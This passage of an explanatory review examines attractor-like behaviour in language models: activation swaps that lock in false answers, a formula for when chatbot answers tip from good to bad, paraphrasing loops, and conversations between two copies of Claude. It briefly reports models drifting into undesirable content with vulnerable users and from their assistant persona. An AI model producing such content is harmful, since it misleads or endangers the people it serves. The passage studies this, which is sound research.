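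To test how easily a run's outcome can be changed, Akarlar swapped activations between a correct run and a false run of the same prompt. The swap replaced the activations at one layer just after the first new token, and the run then continued. Each condition had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts. Activations from a false run made a correct run go wrong in 87.5 per cent of trials at layer 20, the most effective layer. The reverse swap corrected a false run in at most 33.3 per cent of trials, at layer 24. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 per cent for the first swap and 16.0 per cent for the reverse. Akarlar concludes that false answers form a stable basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave, while correct answers are only metastable.

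A plainer explanation for why errors persist is that the model continues consistently from what it has written. Once "Yangon" is in the context, swapping activations does not erase it. One false run went on to describe Yangon as the largest city in Myanmar, which is true and fits the sentence before it. Akarlar concedes that the first differing token changes the input to every later step, so the method measures the consequences of the fork, not its cause. This would also explain why the rescue rate at layer 20 rose from 12.5 to 33.3 per cent when Akarlar repeated the swap over four steps, since the remaining text makes the error more likely at each step and a single correction has little effect.

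Consistency alone doesn't explain the asymmetry, because a correct first word stays in the text too. The basin reading is most plausible here, but the experiment's controls all concern rescue. They show, for instance, that fresh samples were correct 10.4 per cent of the time. For corruption, we also need to know how often a correct run goes wrong after a swap with another correct run, or with no swap at all.

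Akarlar counted 55 per cent of the completions across all 27 prompts as false and 32 per cent as correct, and the eight prompts in the swapping experiment seem to have been harder still. A swap that only disrupted the run and left the model to answer afresh could therefore produce a false answer much of the time, which would look like corruption.

The 87.5 per cent figure is also the highest of 28, so it is probably an overestimate. When Akarlar repeated the swap at the same layer and step in a later series, the rate was 58.3 per cent.

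Akarlar also found that activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything, predict how often the answer will be false (a correlation of 0.78). A clustering algorithm sorted the prompts into five groups by these activations, and Akarlar named one group the "saddle" cluster because about half the answers to its prompts were false. However, the correlation is much weaker within each type of prompt. It is −0.05 for prompts about invented people and things, −0.20 for those with a false premise, and 0.45 for factual ones, though there were only 14 factual prompts and that result falls just short of statistical significance. The activations mostly reflect the type of question, and an error rate near one half is not evidence of a saddle point.

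Disturbing the text would be a fairer test of whether an error has a basin. One could insert a correction after the false statement, then compare how often the model returns to the error with how often it makes the error when the text contains the correct statement from the start. If the model often returned to the error after the correction, consistency with the most recent text would be a poor explanation.

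### A formula for the tipping point

In October 2026 the physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo published a formula for when a chatbot's answer turns from good to bad, as Live Science reported in *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*. They had posted an early version, for a single attention head, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). Tests followed in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (February 2026) and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (May 2026).

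The formula treats an answer as a series of items, each either good (B) or bad (D). B and D are vectors, each the average of the activations for six example phrases, such as "The Earth is round" for B and "The Earth is flat" for D. The formula simplifies an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier in the text, to a weighted average of all the items so far. An item's weight grows exponentially with its dot product with the latest item, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The next item is B or D, whichever has the larger dot product with this average.

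Suppose that the conversation consists of items P and that n good items have followed. The latest item is then B, so each P has weight exp(P·B/s) and each B has weight exp(B·B/s), where s is a constant fixed by the size of the head. Bad content wins as soon as

Σ (P·D − P·B) exp(P·B/s) + n (B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/s) > 0.

Solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B/s) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/s)],

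rounded up to a whole number. Johnson and Huo illustrate it with a prompt item A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5). If s is 1 and the conversation contains A twice, the answer turns bad after two good items. Adding two items of (0.2, 0.2), which lean toward D, brings the change forward to one. Two items of (−0.2, −0.2) delay it to four.

When the prompt favours D from the start, the formula gives n* = 0. When the prompt favours B and B·D is less than B·B, good content reinforces itself and the output never switches to D. Johnson and Huo call B a stable attractor in this case. A delayed switch requires B·D to exceed B·B, which is possible only if D is the longer vector. Transformers rescale their activations before each attention step, which removes much of the difference in length, so delayed switches may be rarer in real models than in the formula.

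Johnson and Huo argue that rescaling and the other missing parts shift the tipping point without removing it. They built 50 versions of a full transformer block with random weights. All 50 eventually produced bad content, 40 of them at step 5, whereas the formula gives step 4. Because the weights were random, this test doesn't show how training affects the tipping point. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the calculation to many layers, but it leaves out the learned matrices and gives each layer a single head.

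The researchers fitted no number in the formula to the models' answers, but they did choose the example phrases. They also chose to take the vectors from the second-to-last layer, because the formula stands in for the last one. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions. The researchers let the model produce one token before calculating the forecast, so it already draws on the start of the answer.

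The February test covered six models with 124 to 410 million weights and three loaded questions, such as "Are vaccines dangerous?". It scored only whether the change came immediately or later, and the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13. A method with a true success rate of 13 in 18 would get 16 or more right about 9 per cent of the time. In May Johnson and Huo added a model with 12 billion weights and reported 19 of 21, but they compared this with a coin toss rather than with always guessing "immediately". The results suggest that the vectors carry some information about which kind of content comes first, but they hardly test the value of n*.

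The May version also reports a prediction made eleven months in advance. It concerns 207,443 chatbot replies in a Stanford collection of conversations from 19 people who had come to harm. The larger the share of undesirable content so far, the more likely the next reply was to be undesirable (odds ratio 4.7), while conversation length made almost no difference (1.04). This confirms a pattern the formula implies, but the analysis used the share of undesirable content rather than the formula's vectors, so it could not check when any conversation would turn undesirable. The same pattern would appear if the model tended to continue with content similar to the text so far, or if users or topics differed.

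Johnson and Huo call the quantity C·(D − B) an order parameter, where C is the model's internal summary of the conversation. In the 12-billion-weight model, it grew through the layers to 405 times its early value on one contested question, but only to 25 times on a question about the capital of France. Both ratios are inflated because the early value is close to zero. The quantity is a useful score for which way the model leans, but nobody has shown that the lean sharpens with system size, which would have to happen if good and bad answers were phases.

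The claim that B can be an attractor is easier to test, because the formula predicts the effect of a disturbance. Suppose B and D have length 1, B·D = 0.5, s = 1, and the prompt is ignored. If one bad item is inserted after a single good item, the next item is bad. If it is inserted after two or more good items, the next item is good. So a bad phrase inserted near the start of a real answer should turn the rest of it bad, and should have less effect if inserted later. An experimenter could check this by inserting the same phrase at different points and comparing the results with undisturbed runs.

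### What carries a run from one token to the next

If a model's activations settled under their own dynamics, the incoming tokens should not account for all of the change in them. Thornhill (2026), in *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions*, tested for this with a method that separates change driven by input from change that a network generates through its own recurrence. In every set of cortical recordings from animals making decisions, recurrence dominated, and its contribution grew when the animal committed to a choice. In five language models working out multi-step answers, input dominated. The models showed no comparable attractor and committed to an answer only at the output layer. As a control, Thornhill compared artificial networks that were equally accurate but differed in architecture, and the measure distinguished those with recurrence from those without.

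This is evidence against basins in the activations, but it doesn't rule out basins in the text, because a model's input includes the tokens it has just written. A repetition loop would count as input-driven by this measure even though it sustains itself.

Jaca and colleagues found a similar pattern, although they describe their results as signs of chaos. They slightly changed the numbers that represent the prompt in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, which always took the most probable token. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the changed and original runs at first produced identical text, and the distance between their activations could shrink. When one token differed, the distance jumped. Exponential curves, which chaos would predict, fitted the distances poorly.

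They then limited the model's context to a window of recent text. With a window of intermediate size, the runs never separated, because identical new text filled the window and pushed out the nudged prompt. Once the difference had left the window, it did not persist in the activations.

Near-ties between tokens could explain the jumps without chaos. At each step, the nudge may reverse the order of the two highest scores if they are close enough. For small nudges, the chance of this is proportional to the nudge's size, so halving the nudge should double the average number of tokens before the runs diverge. In a chaotic system, halving it adds only a fixed delay of ln 2/λ, or about 7 tokens if the Lyapunov exponent λ is 0.1 per token. Measuring the delay for a range of nudge sizes would distinguish the two explanations, but it would require more precise arithmetic than the 16-bit numbers in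 this experiment, whose rounding steps were about as large as the nudges.

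## Repeated paraphrasing: cycles of period two

When a model paraphrases a sentence, then paraphrases the result, and so on, the loop is a simple dynamical system. The model receives only the instruction and the current text at each step, so the current text is the state. The model, the instruction and the sampling settings make up the update rule. Unlike the transcript of a single answer, which only grows, the text in this loop can return exactly to an earlier version.

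*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which models repeatedly paraphrase a sentence, always taking the most probable token. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B changed "begin" to "start", then changed it back, and kept alternating. Each phrasing leads to the other, so the two form a limit cycle of period two. Llama 3.1 8B started from the same sentence but never returned to it, instead alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". The opening sentence is therefore in the basin of Llama's cycle without being part of the cycle.

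Now add some randomness. Suppose each phrasing leads to the other with probability 0.9 and stays as it is with probability 0.1. A run that starts at A is at A again after n rounds with probability

(1 + (−0.8)ⁿ)/2.

This is 0.82 after two rounds, 0.55 after ten and almost exactly 0.5 after thirty. The starting phrasing predicts less and less well which phrasing will appear on even rounds, so strictly speaking the run has no limit cycle. But it keeps alternating. Throughout, the text matches the one from two rounds earlier 82 per cent of the time and the one just before it only 10 per cent of the time. One can detect period two in a noisy loop by comparing these two rates.

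### Some cycle is certain

If the model always takes the most probable token and its texts have a maximum length, the loop must end in a cycle. There are only finitely many possible texts, so one must eventually recur, and because the same text always has the same successor, the sequence repeats from then on. This is true of any model and any instruction, so finding a cycle is not a discovery in itself. The interesting questions are how short the cycle is, how soon the loop reaches it, and whether it persists when tokens are sampled randomly.

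For comparison, a sentence with ten places where the model can choose among four synonyms has 4¹⁰ phrasings, or about a million. If we assigned each phrasing a fixed successor at random, then on average the loop would run for about 1,300 rounds before its first repeat, and the cycle would contain about 640 phrasings. The chance of any repeat within 15 rounds would be about 1 in 9,000.

### How strong the alternation is

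Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran paraphrasing loops for 15 rounds on 1,000 English sentences from sources such as news articles and Yelp reviews. They used eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, and tested four models on 400 Chinese sentences as well. To compare two texts, they counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and scaled the count to lie between 0 and 1. If d is this distance, Tᵢ is the text after round i and M is the number of rounds, their periodicity score is

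τ = 1 − [d(T₃, T₁) + d(T₄, T₂) + … + d(T_M, T_M−2)]/(M − 2).

A score of 1 means that every text is identical to the one two rounds earlier. In English, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86.

A high score doesn't prove that a loop has period two, because a text that never changed would also score 1. Better evidence comes from comparing every round with every other round. Texts from even rounds resembled one another, as did texts from odd rounds, but the two groups differed. In one example about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini wrote in round 7 that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard", in round 8 that it "acts as a protection", and in round 9 that it "serves as a safeguard" again. The round 7 and round 9 texts differ by one added word, "simple", which gives a distance of about 0.06. So the text usually returns to nearly the same wording after two rounds, without repeating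 it exactly.

The loops also appeared in other tasks, with scores of 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese and 0.65 for switching between informal and formal style. These two tasks alternate by design, since every second text is in the other language or style. The scores also show that a round trip changes the text only a little, so the text is close to a fixed point of the round trip.

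### Why two?

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, in which repeated paraphrasing amplifies a model's tendency to produce certain wordings. The model is given only the current text, so it can't be copying the wording from two steps back. The current text must be enough to make that wording likely again.

They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. Perplexity fell over the rounds, so each paraphrase became more predictable from the one before. Reverse perplexity, the same measure for predicting the previous text from the new one, started high and fell to about the same level. A cycle of period two guarantees this convergence. Once the texts alternate, the next paraphrase is identical to the previous text, so the agreement confirms that there is a cycle but doesn't explain why it occurs.

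Their other idea, that paraphrasing is invertible, explains more. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Suppose the model gives every pair of texts a score that is the same in both directions, and always moves to the highest-scoring text other than the current one. If it moves from T₀ to T₁ and then to T₂, it could have returned to T₀ instead, so T₁ and T₂ must score at least as high as T₀ and T₁. Barring ties, the score rises at every step until the model returns to the previous text. With finitely many texts, the score can't rise forever, so the model always ends up alternating between two texts. Real models satisfy these assumptions only roughly, but the argument shows that cycles of period two can arise without any special mechanism.

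Wang and colleagues showed the model the previous text as well as the current one and required the new paraphrase to differ from both. The loop then had period three, which supports this account. The state in this version is a pair of texts, and the most likely wording that the instruction still allows is the one from three rounds earlier.

### How much randomness the cycle survives

When Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, successive texts differed more but still alternated. At even higher temperatures, the model wrote nonsense. However, their standard procedure generated ten candidates in each round and kept the most probable, which removes much of the randomness that a high temperature adds. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the periodicity fell.

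Geng and colleagues sampled without this selection step. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences for 500 rounds each, at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. In the last 50 rounds, about 70 per cent of the runs were still producing new sentences, and only about 8 per cent had narrowed to three sentences or fewer. Most runs kept returning to a core of about ten sentences but also produced rarer ones. The runs had not reached stable long-run odds by the end.

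The two results are compatible, partly because the researchers counted differently. Geng and colleagues treated any change of wording as a new sentence, so the extra "simple" in the filibuster example would make it new, but by Wang and colleagues' measure it is almost a perfect return. Exact repeats also depend on the length of the text. They were uncommon within 50 rounds when Geng and colleagues used whole paragraphs, although individual sentences often came back. Short exact cycles are therefore a feature of nearly deterministic loops, while under ordinary sampling a small set of wordings just appears more often than others.

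This preference appears across several models and instructions. The alternation continued when Wang and colleagues chose at random among four prompts in each round ("paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" and "polish"), and when they alternated among four models. With several models, the state has to include which model goes next, because different models can paraphrase the same text differently. The other models' paraphrases also became more predictable to Llama 3 8B as the rounds went on, which suggests that the models favour similar wordings. Explicitly asking for varied vocabulary and sentence structure had more effect, lowering GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, compared with 0.68 for a direct paraphrase.

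Wang and colleagues also edited 5 per cent of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions to 0.66, and swapping words to 0.62. They take the small effect of synonyms as a sign that the attractor pulls the text back, but the score would fall by only about 0.1 even if the model kept every edit, because texts two rounds apart would differ by only two rounds of edits, or about 10 per cent. To tell whether the model undoes edits or keeps them, one would have to edit the text once and compare later rounds with an unedited run. Another useful test would be to start the loop from several paraphrases of one sentence and check whether they all reach the same pair of texts.

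### The same kind of loop, measured by meaning

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, tracked the meaning of the text instead of its wording. An embedding model turned each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. Tacheny measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, rescaled to match human ratings of sentence pairs.

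Tacheny defines a cluster as a run of consecutive texts that are each at least 0.8 similar to the one before and all lie within a chosen radius of their average. Tacheny calls that average an attractor. A cluster may include up to two violations in a row. A loop is contracting if it eventually stays in one cluster, oscillating if it alternates among several, and exploring if it never settles.

The experiment ran two loops on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at temperature 0.8, each for 50 rounds and starting from the same sentence about music connecting people across cultures and generations. In one loop, the instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while preserving its meaning exactly. In the other, it was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Tacheny classed the rewriting loop as contracting and the negation loop as exploring, and concluded that the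 prompt determines how a loop behaves.

With one run per prompt, the experiment mainly shows that the model followed its instruction to preserve meaning, which would produce texts with similar meanings. Fifty separate paraphrases of the opening sentence would probably form a cluster too, although none of them feeds into the next. If someone changed the meaning partway through, a faithful paraphraser should preserve the new meaning rather than return to the old one.

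The clusters also depend on the chosen radius. The rewriting loop had five clusters at a radius of 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. Tacheny argues that the texts draw closer together over time at every radius. The later cluster is tighter at 0.2, but at 0.1 the last two clusters are looser than the three before them, and the final cluster ends at round 47.

Neither loop counted as oscillating, but the definition makes oscillation hard to detect. A loop that flips between two dissimilar texts every round can never form a cluster, because a cluster requires consecutive texts to be similar. The negation loop came close to this. For long stretches it switched between claims that reality is objective and claims that it is subjective, and its last four texts were about order, chaos, order and chaos. Comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier, as Wang and colleagues did, might have revealed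 an oscillation where Tacheny found exploration.

From round 4 to round 13, the sentences in Tacheny's rewriting loop also switched every round between transcending "cultural boundaries" and bridging "cultural divides". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so their embeddings are very close. The loop therefore looks like a cycle of period two if we compare wording, but like a fixed point if we compare meaning.

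### How much depends on the embedding

Tacheny used a single embedding model and argued that the conclusions depend only on the order of the similarity scores, so any rescaling that preserves this order would give the same result. This holds only if the thresholds are rescaled too. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared the scores of six embedding models with human similarity ratings of the same sentence pairs, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 under one model and 0.19 under another. A threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of all pairs with one model and 84.5 per cent with another. With a model that accepts so many pairs, and without rescaling, even the negation loop might have passed the similarity test.

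Rescaling each model's scores to match the human ratings removed most of these differences, but it can't remove disagreements about order. Two embedding models disagreed about which of two sentence pairs was more similar in 8 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the models. The gap between Tacheny's two loops is probably too wide for these disagreements to matter, since the similarity between consecutive texts was 0.82 to 0.95 in the rewriting loop and mostly 0.2 to 0.6 in the negation loop. The number of clusters and the rounds at which they begin and end are less reliable, because they depend on small differences near a threshold.

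## Models talking to themselves: the "spiritual bliss" state and its successors

When two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each receives the whole conversation so far, whereas a model in a paraphrasing loop receives only the latest text. The transcript keeps growing, so if the conversation settles, it does so only in some property of the recent messages, such as their topic, vocabulary or number of emoji.

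The best-known case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report released with its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Researchers connected two copies of Opus 4 and gave them almost no instructions beyond phrases like "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, or blank messages standing for silence. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it had emerged without intentional training.

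Anthropic's 90 per cent figure describes only the philosophical opening. For the later themes, Anthropic says only "most". Later writers often apply the figure to the whole sequence. Ko and Geiping (2026) write in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that more than 90 per cent of the conversations passed through all three phases (philosophy, gratitude and symbols), and a forum post, *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, puts the figure at about 100 per cent.

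The word counts show the same difference between opening and ending. Anthropic analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns. Nearly all of them shared a vocabulary, but only some broke down into symbols, and a few did so to an extreme degree. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "dance" and "eternal" each appeared in at least 99 per cent. The most widespread emoji, a dizzy star, appeared in 65.5 per cent of conversations, folded hands in 42.5 per cent and the om symbol in 32 per cent. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, or about 3,000 in total, but 2,725 of those came from a single conversation.

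Anthropic also saw the state in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. The model entered the state within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of these interactions. One interaction began with a plan for a network of darknet nodes and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

This is the card's best evidence for a basin, because conversations with very different starting points ended up in the same state. But a share measured at one moment fits more than one kind of system. Perhaps 13 per cent of the starting points lie in the basin and the rest would never reach the state. Or perhaps every conversation has the same small chance of entering it, about 0.28 per cent per turn, and half would have entered it by turn 250. Longer runs would distinguish these possibilities. Testing whether a conversation pushed out of the state returns to it requires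 inserting text and watching what follows.

In another version of the experiment, the copies could end the conversation at any time, and they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. That ending therefore depends heavily on the researchers' rule that each copy must always reply.

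### Newer models end differently

In April 2026 Anthropic published a larger comparison in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of several models, starting from variants of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Consciousness was the main topic in 72 per cent of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5 per cent for either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. The most common topic in Mythos Preview's conversations was the model's uncertainty about its own experience (50 per cent). For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, it was the conversation itself (also 50 per cent).

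The endings changed too. The bliss state appeared in 32 per cent of the conversations of Opus 4.1, a successor to Opus 4, and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. With 200 conversations per model, the true rate for each of these later models is probably below 1.5 per cent. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually ended by exchanging single emoji (66 and 57 per cent of conversations). In 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies stayed coherent but kept returning to their inability to stop. In one, they wrote a sonnet together, said goodbye, and then repeatedly promised each other that the next symbol would be the last. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2.

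The 32 per cent is hard to compare with the "most" reported in 2025 because the definition of bliss changed. The newer analysis defines bliss as long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, and puts exchanges of blank space in a separate category. A year earlier, Anthropic had counted blank messages among the signs of bliss.

Each model has its own weights and therefore its own update rule, so the absence of bliss in Opus 4.5 doesn't show that the state was unstable in Opus 4. It does rule out the idea that language models in general end up in bliss when left alone. The models all lost direction. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but they dropped it within a few turns and then either tried to end the conversation or fell into repetition.

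Anthropic seems to have given the experiment less prominence since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists no section on self-interactions, and neither do the cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September. The Opus 5 card still includes "spiritual behavior", which covers unprompted prayer, mantras and proclamations about the cosmos, among the traits Anthropic scores in its automated tests. Those tests use an investigator model as the partner, so they can't show what two copies of the same model would do alone.

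Enthusiasts have run similar experiments on models from several companies. The blog post *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation* reports that copies of Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that began with "Hello there" settled into a small set of patterns, which were hard to break and differed between models. In another informal survey, which Ko and Geiping cite, Bricknell (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3's conversations ended in distinct clusters and that the opening predicted the cluster. A model with several basins of attraction would produce this result, but so would a model that stays on the topic it started with.

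Small details of the set-up can matter in such surveys. On the forum LessWrong, wyatt_walls questioned whether one survey had given Opus 4.5 the system prompt it described, because the two copies seemed to treat each other as AIs from the start. The commenter also doubted an ending in which the model claimed to be the facilitator. The model's reply there opened with a line, written as if by the human, announcing that the conversation was finished, which looks more like a formatting accident than an attractor.

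### Do debates end in a place specific to the model?

Ko and Geiping made the most systematic attempt to measure such endings. They had models from several developers debate 20 controversial questions, from school uniforms to the death penalty, for 20 turns each, with one side instructed to support a position and the other to oppose it. Both sides were the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. An embedding model turned each reply into 384 numbers, and Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic so that the result reflected how a model argued more than what it argued about. They call a model's final replies in self-play its endpoints, and the region these occupy an "attractor-like basin".

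Ko and Geiping's main evidence is a separation score. Let W(A) be the spread of model A's endpoints, measured as their average squared distance from their centre, and let d² be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of another model B. The score is d²/W(A) for the B with the smallest d². They take a score above one as a sign that the nearest other model lies outside A's spread, and all eight models they scored were above one.

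They could not have been anything else. The difference between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B has three parts: from the first endpoint to A's centre, from A's centre to B's centre, and from there to the second endpoint. If we square this and average over all pairs, the cross terms vanish, because deviations from a centre average zero. With D for the distance between the centres, this leaves

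d² = W(A) + W(B) + D²,

so the score is

d²/W(A) = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + D²/W(A).

It exceeds one for any data in which the endpoints are not all identical. Two models whose endpoints had the same centre and the same spread, and so overlapped completely, would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. The spreads in Ko and Geiping's appendix make it possible to split each score into its parts:

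| Model | Score | Spread of nearest model ÷ own spread | Squared distance between centres ÷ own spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

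Only the last column reflects a difference between centres. Gemini Flash has by far the highest score, mainly because its nearest neighbour is twice as spread out.

The centres probably do differ. With one endpoint for each of 20 topics, chance alone would give Nemotron a value of about 0.06 in the last column, well below its actual 0.31. Several statistics in the appendix test the separation more directly and suggest it is real but modest. The variance between the models' centres is more than twice the variance within the model for Gemini Flash, Qwen and GPT-4o mini, but smaller than the variance within the model for the other five. The silhouette runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouped by model, the endpoints score 0.066, which is more than random labels would produce but close to zero. Grouped by topic, they score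 −0.032. Ko and Geiping conclude that the endpoints cluster by model and not by topic, but they had already removed most of what would make topics cluster by subtracting each topic's average.

If debates on different topics were approaching the same attractor, they should also become more alike. Between the first and last turns, the spread across topics shrank to 60–87 per cent of its original value for three models and grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6 for the other five. This doesn't rule out an attractor, which can be a large region, but it gives no sign that the states are converging.

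Ko and Geiping also tested giving both copies the neutral role of "discussant". The conversations still separated by model, so the assigned sides did not create the pattern. When they repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the runs ended in similar regions, and a second embedding model gave broadly similar geometry. These checks show that the endpoints are reproducible, but the endpoints could simply reflect each model's writing style, since twenty unconnected essays by each model might separate just as well.

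Ko and Geiping would reply that the conversations start in a shared region and move apart over the turns. But the spread at turn 1 is exactly the same for six of the eight models, probably because turn 1 is the opening message, which Ko and Geiping wrote themselves. If so, the shared start is weak evidence about the models. Comparing the models' first replies with their last would be more informative.

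### Which model pulls which

In mixed play, Ko and Geiping measured how far each model moved toward its partner. For a given topic, let a be where model A ends in self-play, b where model B ends in self-play, and m where A ends when it debates B. The pull on A is

α = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|².

The pull is 0 if A does not move toward B's endpoint and 1 if A moves the full distance in that direction. The average pull ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano.

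The pull can be above zero without any influence, though. If a, b and m all differ from one another by the same amount, they form an equilateral triangle. The pull is then 0.5, because m sits above the midpoint of the line from a to b, and its distance from the line is 0.87 of the line's length. The models' average distances from the line were between 0.73 and 0.89, so much of the measured pull could be ordinary variation between conversations. Putting a second self-play run in place of m would test this. Ko and Geiping ran a similar check on the distance from the line, using self-play endpoints from other topics, and got 0.75, compared with a measured average of 0.82.

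The asymmetry between partners is better evidence. Ordinary variation raises the apparent pull on whichever model varies more from run to run. Haiku's endpoints are about four times as spread out as Gemini Flash's, so this bias should probably make the pull on Haiku look larger. Instead, the pull on Gemini Flash was larger by 0.48, give or take about 0.12. Haiku also pulled Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Grok more than they pulled it. With Qwen the difference was only 0.04, within the error, so Ko and Geiping overstate the result when they write that Haiku dominates all its partners. GPT-4.1 nano, which they describe as especially malleable, was tested with only one partner.

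Haiku seems to pass on a habit of commenting on the conversation. A separate model scored every reply for traits such as agreement and flattery. In self-play, Haiku scored 0.33 for commentary on the conversation, compared with 0.12 for Qwen, the next highest. Its partners also commented more than they did in self-play, and the increase was larger than with any other partner. Anthropic found the same habit in Haiku 4.5 with a different prompt and no debate. The agreement between two such different experiments is better evidence of a lasting, model-specific tendency than the geometry is. Showing that the habit is also an attractor would require suppressing the commentary for a few turns and checking whether it returns to its usual level.

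### Three explanations

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed that the bliss state comes from small biases that accumulate. In Ko and Geiping's summary, each copy returns the other's positive tone slightly intensified. If every reply were 10 per cent warmer than the last, 30 replies would multiply the warmth by about 17. Ordinary conversation would then be an unstable fixed point, like 0 in the one-variable map with r = 1, and the tone would drift away from it until something stopped the growth.

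If this account is right, warmth should rise gradually, in a direction already visible in single replies, and it should rise more slowly when the partner does not return it. The debates provide some support. Although the two sides had instructions to disagree, agreement rose from 0.28 in early turns to 0.69 in late ones on a scale from −1 to 1, rebuttals became rarer, and the tone became more positive. The account fits the choice of subject less well, because Opus 4 turned to consciousness quickly and almost every time, which suggests a strong bias from the start rather than a small one that grew.

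A second explanation concerns the assistant character that developers train a model to play. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2025 that developers never fully define this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training data. Ko and Geiping connect this with how the conversations end, suggesting that without a human partner, the character may settle into whichever mode training reinforced most. If so, the endings should change when developers train the character differently, and a clear role should keep a conversation from drifting.

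Both things happened, at least roughly. The endings changed from one Claude generation to the next, although other parts of the training changed too. The bliss state appeared in 13 per cent of the safety tests and in most of the unstructured conversations. The tests gave the model a role, but they also differed from the conversations in partner and length, so the gap may not be due to the role alone.

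The character explanation also predicts a change inside the model, and *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al., 2026) offers a way to measure it. The paper identifies a direction in the activations that tracks how closely a model keeps to its default assistant character. In long conversations, models drifted away from the assistant end of this direction, particularly when the discussion turned to the model itself or the user was vulnerable. Two copies of Opus 4 discussing their own consciousness are an extreme case of models talking about themselves. If the explanation is right, their activations should move away from the assistant end before the text becomes spiritual.

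Drift of this kind shows that a model leaves one region, but not that another region attracts it. The model also computes its activations from the transcript, so the drift may be an effect of the changing text rather than its cause. Researchers could test this by giving the model a spiritual transcript that someone else wrote. If its position on the axis were the same as when it wrote such a transcript itself, the text alone would account for the drift.

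The third explanation is ordinary repetition. Language models tend to continue patterns already in their context, and two copies with no outside input soon have little else to continue. This predicts that most models will end in some kind of loop, that its content will vary, and that new input will break it. Repetition explains the 2,725 spirals, the exchanges of single emoji, and why such different models all lose direction, but not why Opus 4 arrived at gratitude and Sanskrit first.

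The three explanations may describe different stages of the same conversation. A strong bias could determine the subject, mutual warmth could intensify the tone, and repetition could drive the ending once the copies had said goodbye but still had to reply. In the experiment with an exit, the philosophy and gratitude appeared within seven turns and the rest did not, which fits this sequence. A direct test would pair Opus 4 with a partner that supplies new facts in a neutral tone. If repetition causes the ending, new facts should prevent it even when the partner is warm. If accumulating warmth does, a neutral tone should prevent it even without new facts.

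### From attractor to preference

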